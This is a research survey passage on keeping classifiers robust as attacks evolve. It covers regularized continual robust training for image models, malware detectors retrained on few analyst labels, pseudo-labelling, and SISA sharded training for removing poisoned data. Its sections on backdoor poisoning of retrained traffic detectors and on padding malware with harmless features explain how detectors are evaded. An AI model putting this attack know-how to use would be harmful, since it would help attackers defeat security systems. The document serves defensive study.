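Neo's replacement models deal with attacks that a thief has built using a stolen copy, but an attacker can also invent a new kind of attack. Suppose an owner has trained a face recognition system to withstand small changes in brightness, and someone discovers that slightly warping a photograph fools it. A fresh model trained the same way would have the same weakness. The owner has to train the model to resist warping too, while keeping its resistance to brightness changes. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) changes the original training so that later updates start from a better model.

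### A time limit for recovery

Their goal, continual adaptive robustness, comes from the position paper *Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024). Dai, Xiang and colleagues noted that the best defence in a broad benchmark classified only 3.3% of images correctly under the attack that lowered its accuracy most. They thought it unlikely that one model could withstand every present and future attack, and urged researchers to develop ways to update deployed models quickly.

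The 2025 definition uses K(t), the set of attacks the defender knows about at time t. A model h has the worst-case loss

L(h, t) = E[max over P in K(t) of ℓ(h(P(x)), y)]

where x is an image, y is its correct label, P(x) is the image after attack P, and E is the average over images. For each image, only the most damaging known attack counts. The defender must normally keep this loss at or below a limit, δ_known. For a grace period Δt after she discovers a new attack, she only has to meet a looser limit, δ_unknown. A company might, for instance, accept errors on 40% of attacked images in normal times and on 70% during the first 24 hours after learning of a new attack.

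Δt starts when the defender discovers the attack, so it excludes the detection delay. Attackers could fool a classifier for six months with a method unknown to its owner, and the classifier would still satisfy the definition. The position paper also describes a harder goal, adversarial resilience, in which the clock starts when attackers first have the new method. The defender then sees only the attacked inputs, without labels or the original images, and attackers may poison those inputs.

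Continual adaptive robustness avoids these difficulties by assuming that the defender learns the attack's formulation, the rule for how it can change an image. She can then apply the attack to her existing labelled training images instead of collecting and labelling new ones. The position paper argues that this assumption is realistic because researchers publish new attacks and a company's security team may find one first. For attacks that criminals discover and keep secret, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues say the defender would need a monitoring system that can detect and reproduce the attack. They leave such a system to future work.

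### Initial training and short updates

The method is called continual robust training. Before deployment, the defender runs ordinary adversarial training against one known attack for 100 passes through the data. When she learns of a new attack, she fine-tunes the model for ten passes at a much lower learning rate, so that each step changes it less.

She also has to decide which attacks to include in an update. Using only the newest is simple, but the model may become vulnerable to earlier ones again. She can instead try every known attack on each image and train on the most damaging, which takes longer as the list grows. A third method, adapted from Croce and Hein, uses one attack for each batch of images, choosing each attack in proportion to the model's recent error rate under it. If the model gets 30% of images wrong under one attack and 60% under another, it trains on the second twice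 as often.

The new element is a penalty on how far an attack can move the model's logits, the raw scores it gives each label before converting them to probabilities. The training objective for an image is

ℓ(h(P(x)), y) + λ · max over x′ in C(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖

Here h(x) is the list of logits, C(x) contains every image the attack could make from x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a photograph of a cat has logits of 5 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "frog", and an attack can change them to 3, 2 and 0. The model still classifies the image as "cat", but the logits have moved by √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2. With λ at 0.5, the penalty adds 1.1 to the loss.

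Finding the largest possible movement exactly would be slow, so the experiments use a single optimisation step to estimate it. The defender can apply the penalty during initial training, during updates, or during both.

### What the theorem bounds

The argument for the penalty rests on a bound on the difference between a model's losses under two attacks. Let L₁ and L₂ be these losses, with L₁ the larger, and let C₁ and C₂ be the changes each attack can make. Theorem 3.1 says that for n randomly drawn images, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

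L₁(h) − L₂(h) ≤ M₁ · (1/n) · Σ [max over C₁ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ + max over C₂ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖] + D

where D = M₂ · √(ln(2/ρ) / 2n). M₁ limits how fast the loss can change as the logits move, and M₂ is the largest possible loss. D allows for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. With 10,000 images, a maximum loss of 1 and 95% confidence, it is only about 0.014.

If neither attack can move the logits far, the model must do about equally well against both. The defender can't penalise movement under an attack she doesn't know about, but reducing movement under the known attack shrinks half of the bound. She has to hope that the model also becomes less sensitive to other changes, which the theorem does not guarantee.

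A small gap also doesn't mean a low loss. A model that gave every image the same logits would have no gap and no penalty, but with ten equally common labels it would be right only 10% of the time. A corollary partly addresses this by applying the same bound to the gap between the worst-case loss under both attacks and the loss on unaltered images. If a model is accurate on unaltered images and attacks barely change its logits, it must also do well under attack, although the penalty can make that accuracy harder to achieve.

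The theorem's assumptions don't neatly fit either the usual training loss, which has no fixed maximum, or the error rate, which has one but jumps when an answer changes. The theorem also compares two attacks on one fixed model, so it doesn't directly cover what a model loses between one version and the next.

Experiments by Dai and colleagues support the link between logits and losses. When they fine-tuned a model for 25 passes to resist a second attack, the loss gap rose and fell with the logit distance. Both were smaller with the penalty but still grew during fine-tuning. The model's loss on ordinary images fell with or without the penalty, but its worst-case loss fell only with the penalty and rose without it.

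### Accuracy before the first update

The main experiment uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and four attacks. The defender first knows only about an attack that limits the total change to the image. She then learns of a spatial attack, which shifts pixels to warp shapes, then one that limits the change to each pixel, and finally one that alters colours. The table shows the model's accuracy after initial training on only the first attack.

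| Images | Without penalty | With penalty (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.17% | 89.43% |
| Total-change attack (used in training) | 69.70% | 69.84% |
| Spatial attack | 2.08% | 48.23% |
| Per-pixel attack | 28.41% | 34.00% |
| Colour attack | 44.94% | 65.46% |
| Worst of the four for each image | 1.24% | 31.27% |
| Hours of initial training | 8.68 | 17.17 |

The improvement on the spatial attack is notable because the model was not trained on any spatial attacks. However, the error rate on unaltered images rises from 8.8% to 10.6%. Initial training also takes longer, but it is uncertain by how much. The paper reports that the time almost doubles, while a more detailed table in the same paper gives 8.35 and 11.15 hours for these two runs, an increase of only a third. Either way, this training happens before deployment, when there is no attack to respond to.

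A weaker penalty helped much less. In a separate test of 12 attacks, including simulated snow and a kaleidoscope pattern, accuracy on the spatial attack rose from 0.8% to 17.4% with λ at 0.5. The share of images the model classified correctly under all 12 attacks rose from 0.1% to 5.9%, so an attacker who could choose among them for each image would still succeed on about 94% of images.

### The effect of the penalty on updates

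The next table shows the model's accuracy across three updates with the Croce and Hein method. Accuracy is the share of images the model classifies correctly under every attack known at that point. The models in the penalty columns were trained with the penalty both initially and during updates.

| Attack added | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, with penalty | Hours, no penalty | Hours, with penalty |
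|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 48.13% | 55.83% | 2.40 | 3.47 |
| Per-pixel | 28.96% | 35.68% | 2.27 | 2.87 |
| Colour | 29.44% | 34.92% | 2.34 | 3.35 |

Fine-tuning keeps the updates short. The regularisation penalty makes each update 26% to 45% longer, so by itself it lengthens the time during which attackers can exploit the classifier. But it also reduces the number of attacks that succeed before and after the update.

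Suppose attackers submit 100 spatially altered images an hour while the defender runs the first update. The old model misclassifies about 235 of them during a 2.40-hour update without the penalty, compared with about 180 during a 3.47-hour update with it. If the defender also took 72 hours to discover the attack, the totals would be about 7,300 without the penalty and 3,900 with it. The penalty helps most when detection is slow, which the definition does not cover.

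An update can also weaken the model against attacks the defender hasn't discovered yet. After the spatial update, accuracy on the per-pixel attack fell from 34.0% to 15.4% with the penalty and from 28.4% to 14.4% without it. The penalty's advantage on that attack therefore shrank from 5.6 to 1.0 percentage points before the defender learned of the attack.

### Forgetting earlier attacks

A model that learns something new often gets worse at what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Adversarial training may increase this forgetting. In *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, Mi, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training speeds up forgetting in the related problem of teaching a model new categories of image.

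In the CIFAR-10 experiment, fine-tuning on the spatial attack alone reduced accuracy on the original total-change attack from 69.7% to 45.5%. With the penalty, accuracy fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%. The difference between update methods was even larger by the end of the sequence.

| Attacks used in each update | Penalty | Accuracy on spatial attack after third update | Accuracy under all four attacks | Hours for third update |
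|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | No | 3.9% | 2.5% | 3.11 |
| Newest only | Yes | 25.8% | 19.2% | 4.24 |
| One per batch, chosen by error | No | 44.8% | 29.4% | 2.34 |
| One per batch, chosen by error | Yes | 58.5% | 34.9% | 3.35 |
| Most damaging for each image | No | 57.5% | 36.0% | 8.45 |

Training again on old attacks prevents more forgetting than the penalty does. It is also easy here because the defender can generate every earlier attack and doesn't need to store old examples. The penalty mainly helps by bringing the quick method close to the slow one, which had slightly better worst-case accuracy but took two and a half times as long.

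Dai and colleagues also applied the penalty only during updates, using 144 pairs of initial and new attacks on ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten categories. The penalty usually raised accuracy under both attacks, by up to 8.7 percentage points, but tended to lower accuracy on unaltered images.

The researchers also tested a penalty that is faster to compute, which measures how far the logits move when random noise replaces the attack. During initial training, it helped against unfamiliar attacks about as much as the original penalty, but it lowered accuracy on the attack used in training. During updates, it reduced accuracy on both attacks in many of the pairs. A defender could therefore save time by using random noise in initial training, but should avoid it when fine-tuning.

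### Fine-tuning compared with starting again

Dai and colleagues compared the whole sequence with three ways of training a new model on all four attacks at once. The last column shows how much training the defender still has to do when she discovers the fourth attack.

| Method | Accuracy under all four attacks | Total hours | Hours after the fourth discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, most damaging attack for each image | 37.4% | 61.09 | 61.09 |
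| From scratch, average over all attacks | 30.4% | 51.55 | 51.55 |
| From scratch, random attack for each batch | 30.8% | 13.15 | 13.15 |
| Initial training and three updates, with penalty | 34.9% | 26.86 | 3.35 |

Training from scratch with random selection takes about half as many hours in total as the sequence of updates, so a defender who knew all four attacks at the start might reasonably choose it. But 17.17 of the sequence's 26.86 hours come before deployment, and the rest are divided among three later updates, each responding to a new attack. A defender who learned of the attacks one at a time would have to train from scratch again after each discovery. Dai and colleagues estimate that this would take about 44 hours in all, compared with about 17 for initial training and updates without the penalty.

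The comparison slightly favours training from scratch, because the times for new models stop at their best pass through the data, while the times for updates include all ten passes. Even so, if a defender took 72 hours to discover the fourth attack, updating instead of training from scratch with random selection would save 9.8 hours, or about 12% of the total time until a trained replacement was ready. These figures exclude checking and redeployment.

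### Other images and another order of attacks

The advantage over starting again was largely specific to CIFAR-10. The next table shows accuracy under all four attacks after the last update when the same sequence was run on ImageNette and on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 categories.

| Data | Updates, no penalty | Updates, with penalty | Best model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
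| CIFAR-10 | 29.4% | 34.9% | 37.4% |
| ImageNette | 36.3% | 42.6% | 55.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.6% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

On ImageNette the penalty helped, but the result was still 13 percentage points below the best new model. The final update took about half an hour and the new model took 14.6 hours, so an owner could deploy the update first and replace it the next day. On CIFAR-100 the penalty made the final result worse. Before the first update, it had raised accuracy on the spatial attack from 4.2% to only 6.2% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by four points. Dai and colleagues suggest that resisting several attacks is very hard on this data.

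The order of attacks also mattered. In a second sequence, which started with the per-pixel attack and ended with the total-change attack, the penalty raised final accuracy by only 1.0 point on CIFAR-10, 1.4 on ImageNette and 0.1 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the model that started with the per-pixel attack without the penalty reached 37.2%, compared with 34.9% for the model that started with the total-change attack with the penalty. The first model's initial training also took less than half as long. Choosing a good first attack may therefore matter more than adding the penalty, but it is still unclear how to choose one without knowing which attacks will follow.

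### Updating from a few captured examples

*Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) does not assume that the defender can generate the new attack herself. She has only a few labelled examples, which might come from users, web crawlers or the security department. Wang, Ling and colleagues point out that waiting for more examples lets more attacks succeed.

Their system keeps the original classifier and trains a second model to handle attacked images. The second model treats each category under each attack as a separate class. With ten categories, if cats are class 3, cats altered by the second new attack become class 23, and the last digit still identifies the image as a cat. During initial training, the defender creates empty classes for future attacks and trains the model to leave room for them in its internal representations. She can then freeze most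 of the model and fit only the new classes, which reduces the risk of memorising a handful of examples. To limit forgetting, she keeps one typical representation per class and attack instead of old images.

Regularised adversarial training directly prepares a classifier for later retraining, but the tests assume that attackers know the original classifier's design and nothing about the defence. Dai and colleagues add that the attacks all make the same kind of per-pixel change and differ only in how they search for it. Adapting to another search method is probably easier than adapting to attacks that warp shapes or alter colours.

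To reduce forgetting, Wang, Wang and Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, add small modules to a large pretrained image model whose parameters stay fixed. All attacks share these modules, but the defender trains a separate router for each new attack to select which modules to use. Incoming images aren't labelled by attack, so another network selects the router. After five attacks on ImageNet, the system classified 67% to 70% of images correctly under each attack, compared with 57% to 59% for the strongest alternative.

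It trains only 58,000 parameters, while the other methods train at least 82 million. But its reported computation is only 38% lower than that of the alternative that needs the least, presumably because every image still has to pass through the large fixed model. The comparison covers computation and memory, but not how long updates take. The reported tests use standard attacks, but an attacker might also try to make the system choose the wrong router.

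In *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three of the same researchers addressed the shortage of examples. Their method stores a statistical summary of the representations from earlier attacks and samples from it during each update. According to the *Supplementary Materials for "Robustness Under Data Scarcity"* (2026), a model that learned ten attacks in turn from ten examples per category classified 25% to 28% of ImageNet images correctly under each attack. The best alternative never exceeded 25%. When the model learned five attacks, each from at most ten examples in each of only ten categories, the new method reached 22% to 33%.

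Some of these figures need checking. In the supplement, the new method's results against attacks of different strengths are exactly the same as the router system's in the 2025 paper, but with the four attack results in reverse order. They would mean that the new model resists strong attacks about twice as well as weak ones, so that table is probably wrong. The supplement also describes the method's computing requirements as the lowest, but they are only 0.1% below the next lowest. The method would instead save a defender time by letting her start the update after collecting fewer examples.

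## Malware detectors trained to recognise unfamiliar programs

Malware researchers can test a detector on programs that criminals released, in the order they appeared, so they don't have to simulate attacks. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, did this with Android apps from 2012 to 2021. Their method trains a detector so that new kinds of malware stand out from what it has learned, then sends a few of the most unfamiliar apps to human analysts each month. If the method works, it shortens labelling, which is often the longest part of recovery time for malware.

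### Why the test has to follow the calendar

Kantchelian and colleagues found that shuffling data before splitting it into training and test sets makes a detector look better at handling new attacks than it is. One reason is that shuffling spreads each malware family, a group of closely related malicious programs, across both sets, so the detector has already learned from relatives of most of the malware in the test.

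Chen and colleagues tested a detector made of decision trees. On shuffled apps from 2012, it had an f-measure of 0.997. Over the first six months of 2013, it averaged 0.886, even though they retrained it every month with 50 newly labelled apps. A version with fewer trees did slightly worse on the shuffled apps but better in 2013, so a shuffled test can lead engineers to choose the wrong settings.

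The training labels also need to be ones that were available at the time. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) found that using later labels raised a detector's measured detection rate from 72% to 91%. *TESSERACT* (2024), which provides software for finding such biases, reports that even with correct dating, retrained classifiers may perform inconsistently over time.

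In a month-by-month test, researchers train a detector on the first year of apps and use the next six months to choose its settings. Each month after that, the detector classifies that month's apps before learning from any of them. The researchers then record its errors, reveal the labels of a fixed number of apps and update the detector.

### Placing related programs close together

Chen and colleagues describe each app by thousands of yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests and the network addresses it contains. A neural network called an encoder turns these features into a list of 128 numbers. A second, smaller network uses those numbers to classify the app as malicious or benign.

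Contrastive training adjusts the encoder by comparing pairs of apps. An earlier system, CADE, pulled apps of the same family together and pushed all other pairs apart, so it treated two malware families as no more alike than malware and a harmless app. When Chen and colleagues trained an encoder this way on two malware families and harmless apps, it placed half the apps from a third family in or near the harmless region. They therefore gave malware families an intermediate degree of similarity. For app i, the contrastive loss is

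L_hc(i) = avg_related max(0, d_ij − m) + avg_family d_ij + avg_opposite max(0, 2m − d_ij)

where d_ij is the distance between apps i and j, and m is a margin the designer chooses. "Related" pairs are two harmless apps, or two malicious apps from different families. "Family" pairs are malicious apps from the same family, and "opposite" pairs have one app of each kind. The full training loss is

L = Σ L_hc(i) + λ · Σ L_ce(i)

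where L_ce is the ordinary classification loss and λ sets the balance.

Suppose m is 1 and two apps are 0.4 apart. If they belong to the same malware family, the pair contributes 0.4 to the loss, so training pulls them closer. If they belong to different malware families, the pair contributes nothing. If only one is malware, the pair contributes 1.6, so training pushes them apart. Malware should end up in one large cluster with a smaller cluster for each family, and a new family should land nearer to other malware than to harmless apps.

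### Choosing what the analysts see

An app that fits this arrangement badly is probably new in some way. The loss would measure the misfit, but calculating it requires a label, and a new app has none. Chen and colleagues use the detector's own answer as a temporary label and compare the app with its nearest neighbours among the labelled training apps. They call the result the pseudo loss:

score(i) = avg_same max(0, d_ij − m) + avg_opposite max(0, 2m − d_ij) − λ · ln p_i

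Here "same" means neighbours whose true label matches the detector's prediction, "opposite" means the other neighbours, and p_i is the probability the detector gives to its prediction. The family term drops out because the detector doesn't predict a family.

The following example uses invented numbers, with m and λ both equal to 1 and all neighbours of one kind at the same distance.

| App | Detector's answer | Probability | Distance to harmless neighbours | Distance to malicious neighbours | Score |
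|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Malicious | 0.98 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| B | Harmless | 0.95 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.35 |
| C | Harmless | 0.60 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.71 |
| D | Harmless | 0.99 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.01 |

If the analysts can examine only one app, they get B. The detector is 95% sure that B is harmless, but B lies closer to malware than to harmless apps. Ordinary uncertainty sampling, which picks the apps with the least confident answers, would send C instead. If the analysts could examine two apps, they would get B and C. Predict-Detect also looked for conflicting evidence when choosing inputs to label, but it did so by comparing two models' answers.

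The analysts label each chosen app as harmless or malicious and name its family. Chen and colleagues then fine-tune the existing detector. The new labels may make up less than 1% of the training set, so they would barely affect a detector trained from scratch. The existing detector already classifies the old apps well, so the new ones produce the largest losses and have the most influence on the update. On the older apps, an update takes ten minutes on one graphics processor.

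### Missed malware at different labelling budgets

The older collection has about 320,000 apps from 2012 to 2018, and the newer one has about 100,000 from 2019 to 2021. Around 10% of each is malware. The table compares the new method with the published method that usually performed best in the tests, a linear classifier with uncertainty sampling. The false negative rate is the share of malware the detector misses. All figures are monthly averages.

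| Apps | Labels a month | False negatives, linear | False negatives, new method | False positives, linear | False positives, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 50 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 0.61% | 0.52% |
| Older | 100 | 15.4% | 13.7% | 0.68% | 0.44% |
| Older | 200 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 0.86% | 0.48% |
| Older | 400 | 12.9% | 7.8% | 0.90% | 0.50% |
| Newer | 50 | 48.8% | 27.7% | 0.29% | 0.53% |
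| Newer | 100 | 43.1% | 27.4% | 0.32% | 0.41% |
| Newer | 200 | 40.3% | 27.7% | 0.37% | 0.39% |
| Newer | 400 | 34.7% | 21.5% | 0.43% | 0.31% |

Without any updates, a detector trained on 2012 apps missed 38% of later malware on average. With 200 labels a month, the new training alone reduced missed malware from 14.1% to 11.9%, the new score alone reduced it to 11.0%, and both together reduced it to 9.4%.

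Chen and colleagues report an eightfold reduction in analysts' work. On the older apps, their method reached an f-measure of 0.89 with 50 labels a month, while the best earlier method needed 400. At half an hour per app, that is 25 hours of work a month instead of 200. The reduction on these apps was smaller when the target was to miss no more malware than the linear classifier did with 400 labels. The new method then needed between 100 and 200 labels, a two- to fourfold reduction. On the newer apps, it missed less malware with 50 labels than the linear classifier did with 400.

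One episode comes close to showing a recovery. In June 2014, both detectors misclassified every app from Mecor, a family of ransomware, which locks a victim's device or data and demands payment. Mecor made up 47% of the malware they missed that month. The new method sent Mecor apps to the analysts in June, and its f-measure rose from 0.83 to 0.94 in July. The linear classifier never selected any Mecor apps, and it performed poorly for the rest of the year. This is only one family, but it shows how choosing better apps to label can end an attack that would otherwise continue for months, with the same amount of labelling.

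Chen and colleagues simulated the analysts in this test by taking labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs. The verdicts they used had had years to settle. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) cites an analysis in which antivirus programs took about 19 days to detect most threats. An expert could be quicker, but experts are scarce. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that an average company can review 80 programs a day, while developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google Play. At 80 programs a day, 400 labels would take five days.

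### Later tests of the same detector

Retests have been less favourable to Chen and colleagues' detector. In *ADAPT*, Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) removed duplicate apps from both collections and compared the detector with XGBoost, a widely used method that builds decision trees in sequence. They gave each detector 50 labels a month.

| Detector and choice of apps | F-measure, older apps | F-measure, newer apps | False negatives, newer apps |
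|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' method | 0.867 | 0.685 | 40.3% |
| XGBoost, random choice | 0.792 | 0.625 | 47.7% |
| XGBoost, least confident answers | 0.887 | 0.813 | 29.0% |

In the original study, the new method had reached 0.892 and 0.799, while decision trees with uncertainty sampling had done much worse, missing 50% of the newer malware at the same budget. Weak settings for the rival methods may explain part of that gap, especially as Chen and colleagues themselves found that settings made a big difference. Choosing apps carefully still clearly beat choosing them at random.

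*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) reports a harder test. Ten detectors were trained on Google Play apps from 2021 and tested from July 2022 to December 2024, with 400 labels a month. Chen and colleagues' detector averaged an f-measure of only 0.39, and the best of the ten reached 0.44. Every detector's performance fell by between 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points a month.

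This retest used an adapted version that was trained without family labels and chose apps by ordinary uncertainty, so it doesn't measure the full method. The apps were also harder to classify. Herzog and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least two antivirus programs flagged it, while Chen and colleagues had required more than 15 for their newer collection. On the two older collections, Herzog and colleagues found little or no such decline.

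They also checked whether the pseudo loss finds a detector's mistakes. The 400 apps with the highest pseudo loss each month contained 17.2% of the errors, compared with 27.4% for the 400 apps classified with the least confidence and 11.7% for 400 chosen at random. By the last six months, the pseudo loss was slightly worse than chance at ranking errors above correct answers.

App D in the worked example suggests a reason. If D were malware that closely resembled harmless apps, its score would still be 0.01 and no analyst would see it. Herzog and colleagues found a similar problem with CADE, which also assumes that mistakes lie far from familiar apps. Among the 1% of apps that CADE ranked as most familiar, the detector got 16.8% wrong, about twice the overall error rate. Ranking apps by unfamiliarity works well for finding a new family such as Mecor but poorly for finding malware that imitates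 ordinary software.

*McNdroid* (2026) found that Chen and colleagues' method adapted better than CADE, but both performed much worse on later apps, and it concluded that a shortage of labels was not the only cause. Newer methods continue to reduce the labelling needed. In *HYDRA* (2026), a detector given 50 labels a month missed a median of 39% of malware, compared with 41% for a rival, DREAM, given 400. The paper cautions that the number of labels is only a rough measure of the work involved, since some programs take much longer to analyse than others.

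Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, compared eight ways of choosing which programs to label on both Android and Windows. On Windows, a detector that was never updated caught 56.6% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. Labelling every program raised this to 86.7%, labelling a well-chosen tenth raised it to 85.5%, and labelling a random tenth raised it to 79.0%. A tenth of this collection is still almost 150,000 programs, which would take about five years to label at 80 a day.

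### Letting the detector label programs itself

A detector can also be retrained on its own confident answers, called pseudo-labels, without waiting for analysts. However, each update can reinforce its mistakes. Minnei and colleagues found that updating with pseudo-labels alone was worse than not updating at all. On Windows, the detector caught 56.6% of malware without updates and at best 52.3% with them. Pseudo-labels did help when analysts labelled a few programs first, mainly when the labelling budget was below 2% of new programs.

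Alam and colleagues had more success by setting different confidence thresholds for the two labels. Their XGBoost detector needed about 97% confidence to label an app harmless, but only about 70% to label one malicious. They argue that malware changes faster than ordinary software, so a detector with a high threshold for both labels would rarely learn from new malware. They also trained on altered copies and mixtures of apps to make the detector's confidence more accurate.

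| Retraining method | False negatives, older apps | False positives, older apps | False negatives, newer apps | False positives, newer apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 42.7% | 0.97% | 65.6% | 0.66% |
| Pseudo-labels | 22.2% | 2.26% | 56.6% | 0.24% |
| True labels | 17.6% | 0.67% | 41.2% | 0.52% |

On the older apps, pseudo-labels provided most of the benefit of true labels but more than doubled the false positive rate. On the newer apps, the detector still missed more than half the malware. Alam and colleagues say that labels from analysts may eventually become necessary, so the method is most useful as a stopgap until those labels arrive. Adding pseudo-labels to 50 analyst-provided labels a month raised the f-measure by less than 0.01 on both collections.

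For Windows malware, *LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) uses unlabelled programs directly in training before the detector assigns them pseudo-labels. Li and Bertino report that it performs as well as the best methods that had true labels for 300 of the new programs.

### Attackers who avoid looking unfamiliar

Yang and colleagues found that attackers can evade a classifier and its drift detector together, though stronger attacks sometimes backfire. *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024), which introduced DREAM, partly answers this by citing research in which an existing drift detector unexpectedly caught malware designed to evade a classifier.

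Yang and colleagues note that having analysts inspect more programs also makes evasion harder. In most of their experiments, analysts examined the 500 strangest programs out of about 4,000 or 6,000. Chen and colleagues' smallest labelling budget covers about 1% of a month's apps, and labelling so few probably makes it easier for attackers to avoid inspection. Attackers may also want analysts to select their programs, to corrupt the retraining data.

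Another remedy is to make the classifier harder to fool. Attackers often add harmless code to malware, because many detectors in effect add up the evidence, and enough harmless features can outweigh the malicious ones. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents MalSets, a detector whose malware score cannot fall when someone adds features to an app. MalSets converts each feature into a list of numbers, keeps only the largest value in each position across all the lists, and calculates a score that never falls when those values rise.

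MalSets can also use features that appeared after training. In the Google Play collection, 85% of the distinct features in the test period never occurred in the training year, and detectors with a fixed list of features ignore them. In a 30-month test with monthly labelling, none of five kinds of attack evaded MalSets, and it had the highest f-measure of all the detectors under attack. But the attacks could only add content, and MalSets' guarantee doesn't cover attackers who remove or disguise the malicious features.

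### Error by the month and attacks by the day

With a collection of dated programs, researchers can measure how much malware a detector misses each month for a given amount of labelling, and can see bad periods that are not visible in an average. With 200 labels a month, the linear classifier missed more than 20% of malware in each of nine months, mostly in 2014 and 2015.

The malware collections can't show whether malware changed in response to the detector being tested. Nobody had deployed Chen and colleagues' detector in 2014, so Mecor's developers could not have been trying to evade it. They may have been evading other products or simply writing something new. Ordinary apps also change. Malware might therefore adapt to a deployed detector faster than the collections suggest.

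The monthly steps also don't show how many days an attack worked. If an update at the end of June stops Mecor, an app released on 1 June had a month to spread and one released on 29 June had a day or two, but the test counts each as one missed program. Alam and colleagues report absolute exposure, a running total of missed malware, but it doesn't show how long each program stayed undetected or how many people installed it.

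Some of the delay comes from the update schedule. With monthly updates, new malware waits an average of about 15 days for the next update, even if labelling takes no time. Splitting a monthly budget of 200 labels into weekly batches of 50 would reduce the average wait to three or four days without extra analysis, though each update would have fewer examples of any new family. Chen and colleagues tested only monthly updates.

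## Sharded training: removing poisoned data without retraining everything

When a malware detector is retrained on new apps every month, attackers can plant their own samples among them. More frequent updates give attackers more chances to poison the training data, and faster ones leave less time to check it. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) studies one such attack on detectors of malicious network traffic. The attacker adds a hidden pattern to harmless samples, which the defender collects and correctly labels as harmless. After retraining, the detector treats the pattern as a sign of harmless traffic, so the attacker can add it to malicious traffic to avoid detection. In the eight poisoned detectors chosen for the study, 77% to 86% of such attacks worked, while accuracy on clean data stayed above 97%.

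To recover, the defender has to find the poisoned samples, delete them and retrain. Sharded training can make the last of these steps faster.

### Shards, slices and saved models

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, designed SISA training (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced, Aggregated) for companies whose users ask them to delete personal data. They explicitly exclude poisoning because deletion is more demanding. After a deletion, the model must be one the company could have trained without the record, whereas after poisoning the defender only needs to undo the damage. A method that meets the stricter requirement should also work for removing poison, provided the defender knows which records to delete.

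Removing a record's influence from an ordinary neural network is hard because each training step after the record is used builds on its effects. There is no efficient way to calculate what the parameters would have been without the record, so the reliable solution is to retrain from scratch without it.

With SISA, the owner divides the data at random into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. Each record is in only one shard, so removing it means retraining only one model.

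The owner also divides each shard into slices. She trains the model on the first slice, saves a copy, adds the second slice, continues training, saves another copy, and so on. To remove a record from slice 7, she goes back to the copy saved after slice 6 and trains again from there.

Slices save less work than shards because each stage trains on all the slices added so far, which makes the later stages the longest. For one record in a random position, retraining a shard with R slices takes on average 2/3 + 1/(3R) of the original work, so slicing makes retraining at most 1.5 times faster on average. But if the record is in the last of 50 slices, retraining is 25.5 times faster. A defender who adds data in order of arrival could therefore undo a recent poisoning much faster than an old one. Slicing doesn't help with decision trees, which are common in malware detection, because adding data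 means rebuilding the tree from scratch.

### One bad record and twenty

Suppose the owner has ten shards. Removing one bad record means retraining one model, or a tenth of the total work. If K bad records are scattered at random among S shards, the average number of affected shards is

S · (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

With ten shards and 20 bad records, each shard has a 0.9^20, or 12%, chance of containing none of them, so on average 8.8 shards need retraining.

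| Bad records | Shards to retrain, out of 10 | Speed-up over full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 1.0 |

These figures assume that the owner removes all the bad records together. If she retrained a shard each time she found one of the 20, she would do about twice as much work as a full retraining. She can avoid this by waiting until she has found them all, but the attack keeps working in the meantime.

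Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only with fewer than about three deletions per shard. With 20 shards, sharding and slicing both helped when deletions made up less than 0.003% of the data. They consider this enough for privacy requests, which in practice concern about one record in a million. Poisoning experiments often corrupt 1% of the data or more, over 300 times the 0.003% limit, and random sharding would then save almost no time.

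The owner could keep the poison in fewer shards. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the records that people are most likely to ask to delete. When they simulated users in three countries with different rates of deletion requests, grouping reduced the expected retraining, but accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for random shards.

A defender could group records by source or by week of arrival to limit the damage from poisoning. A campaign from one source would then corrupt one model. The other models might outvote it, and the defender could ignore its vote while retraining it. But each model would learn from a narrower range of data, which would probably reduce accuracy further, and attackers could send poisoned data from many sources.

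### Measured speed-ups and their costs

The main experiments used 20 shards with 50 slices each. The table compares the reported speed-ups with what the formula predicts for shards alone.

| Data | Records | Deleted | Reported speed-up | Predicted, shards alone | Accuracy lost, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 250,000 | 8 | 4.63 | 3.0 | Under 2 |
| House numbers | 604,833 | 18 | 2.45 | 1.7 | Under 2 |
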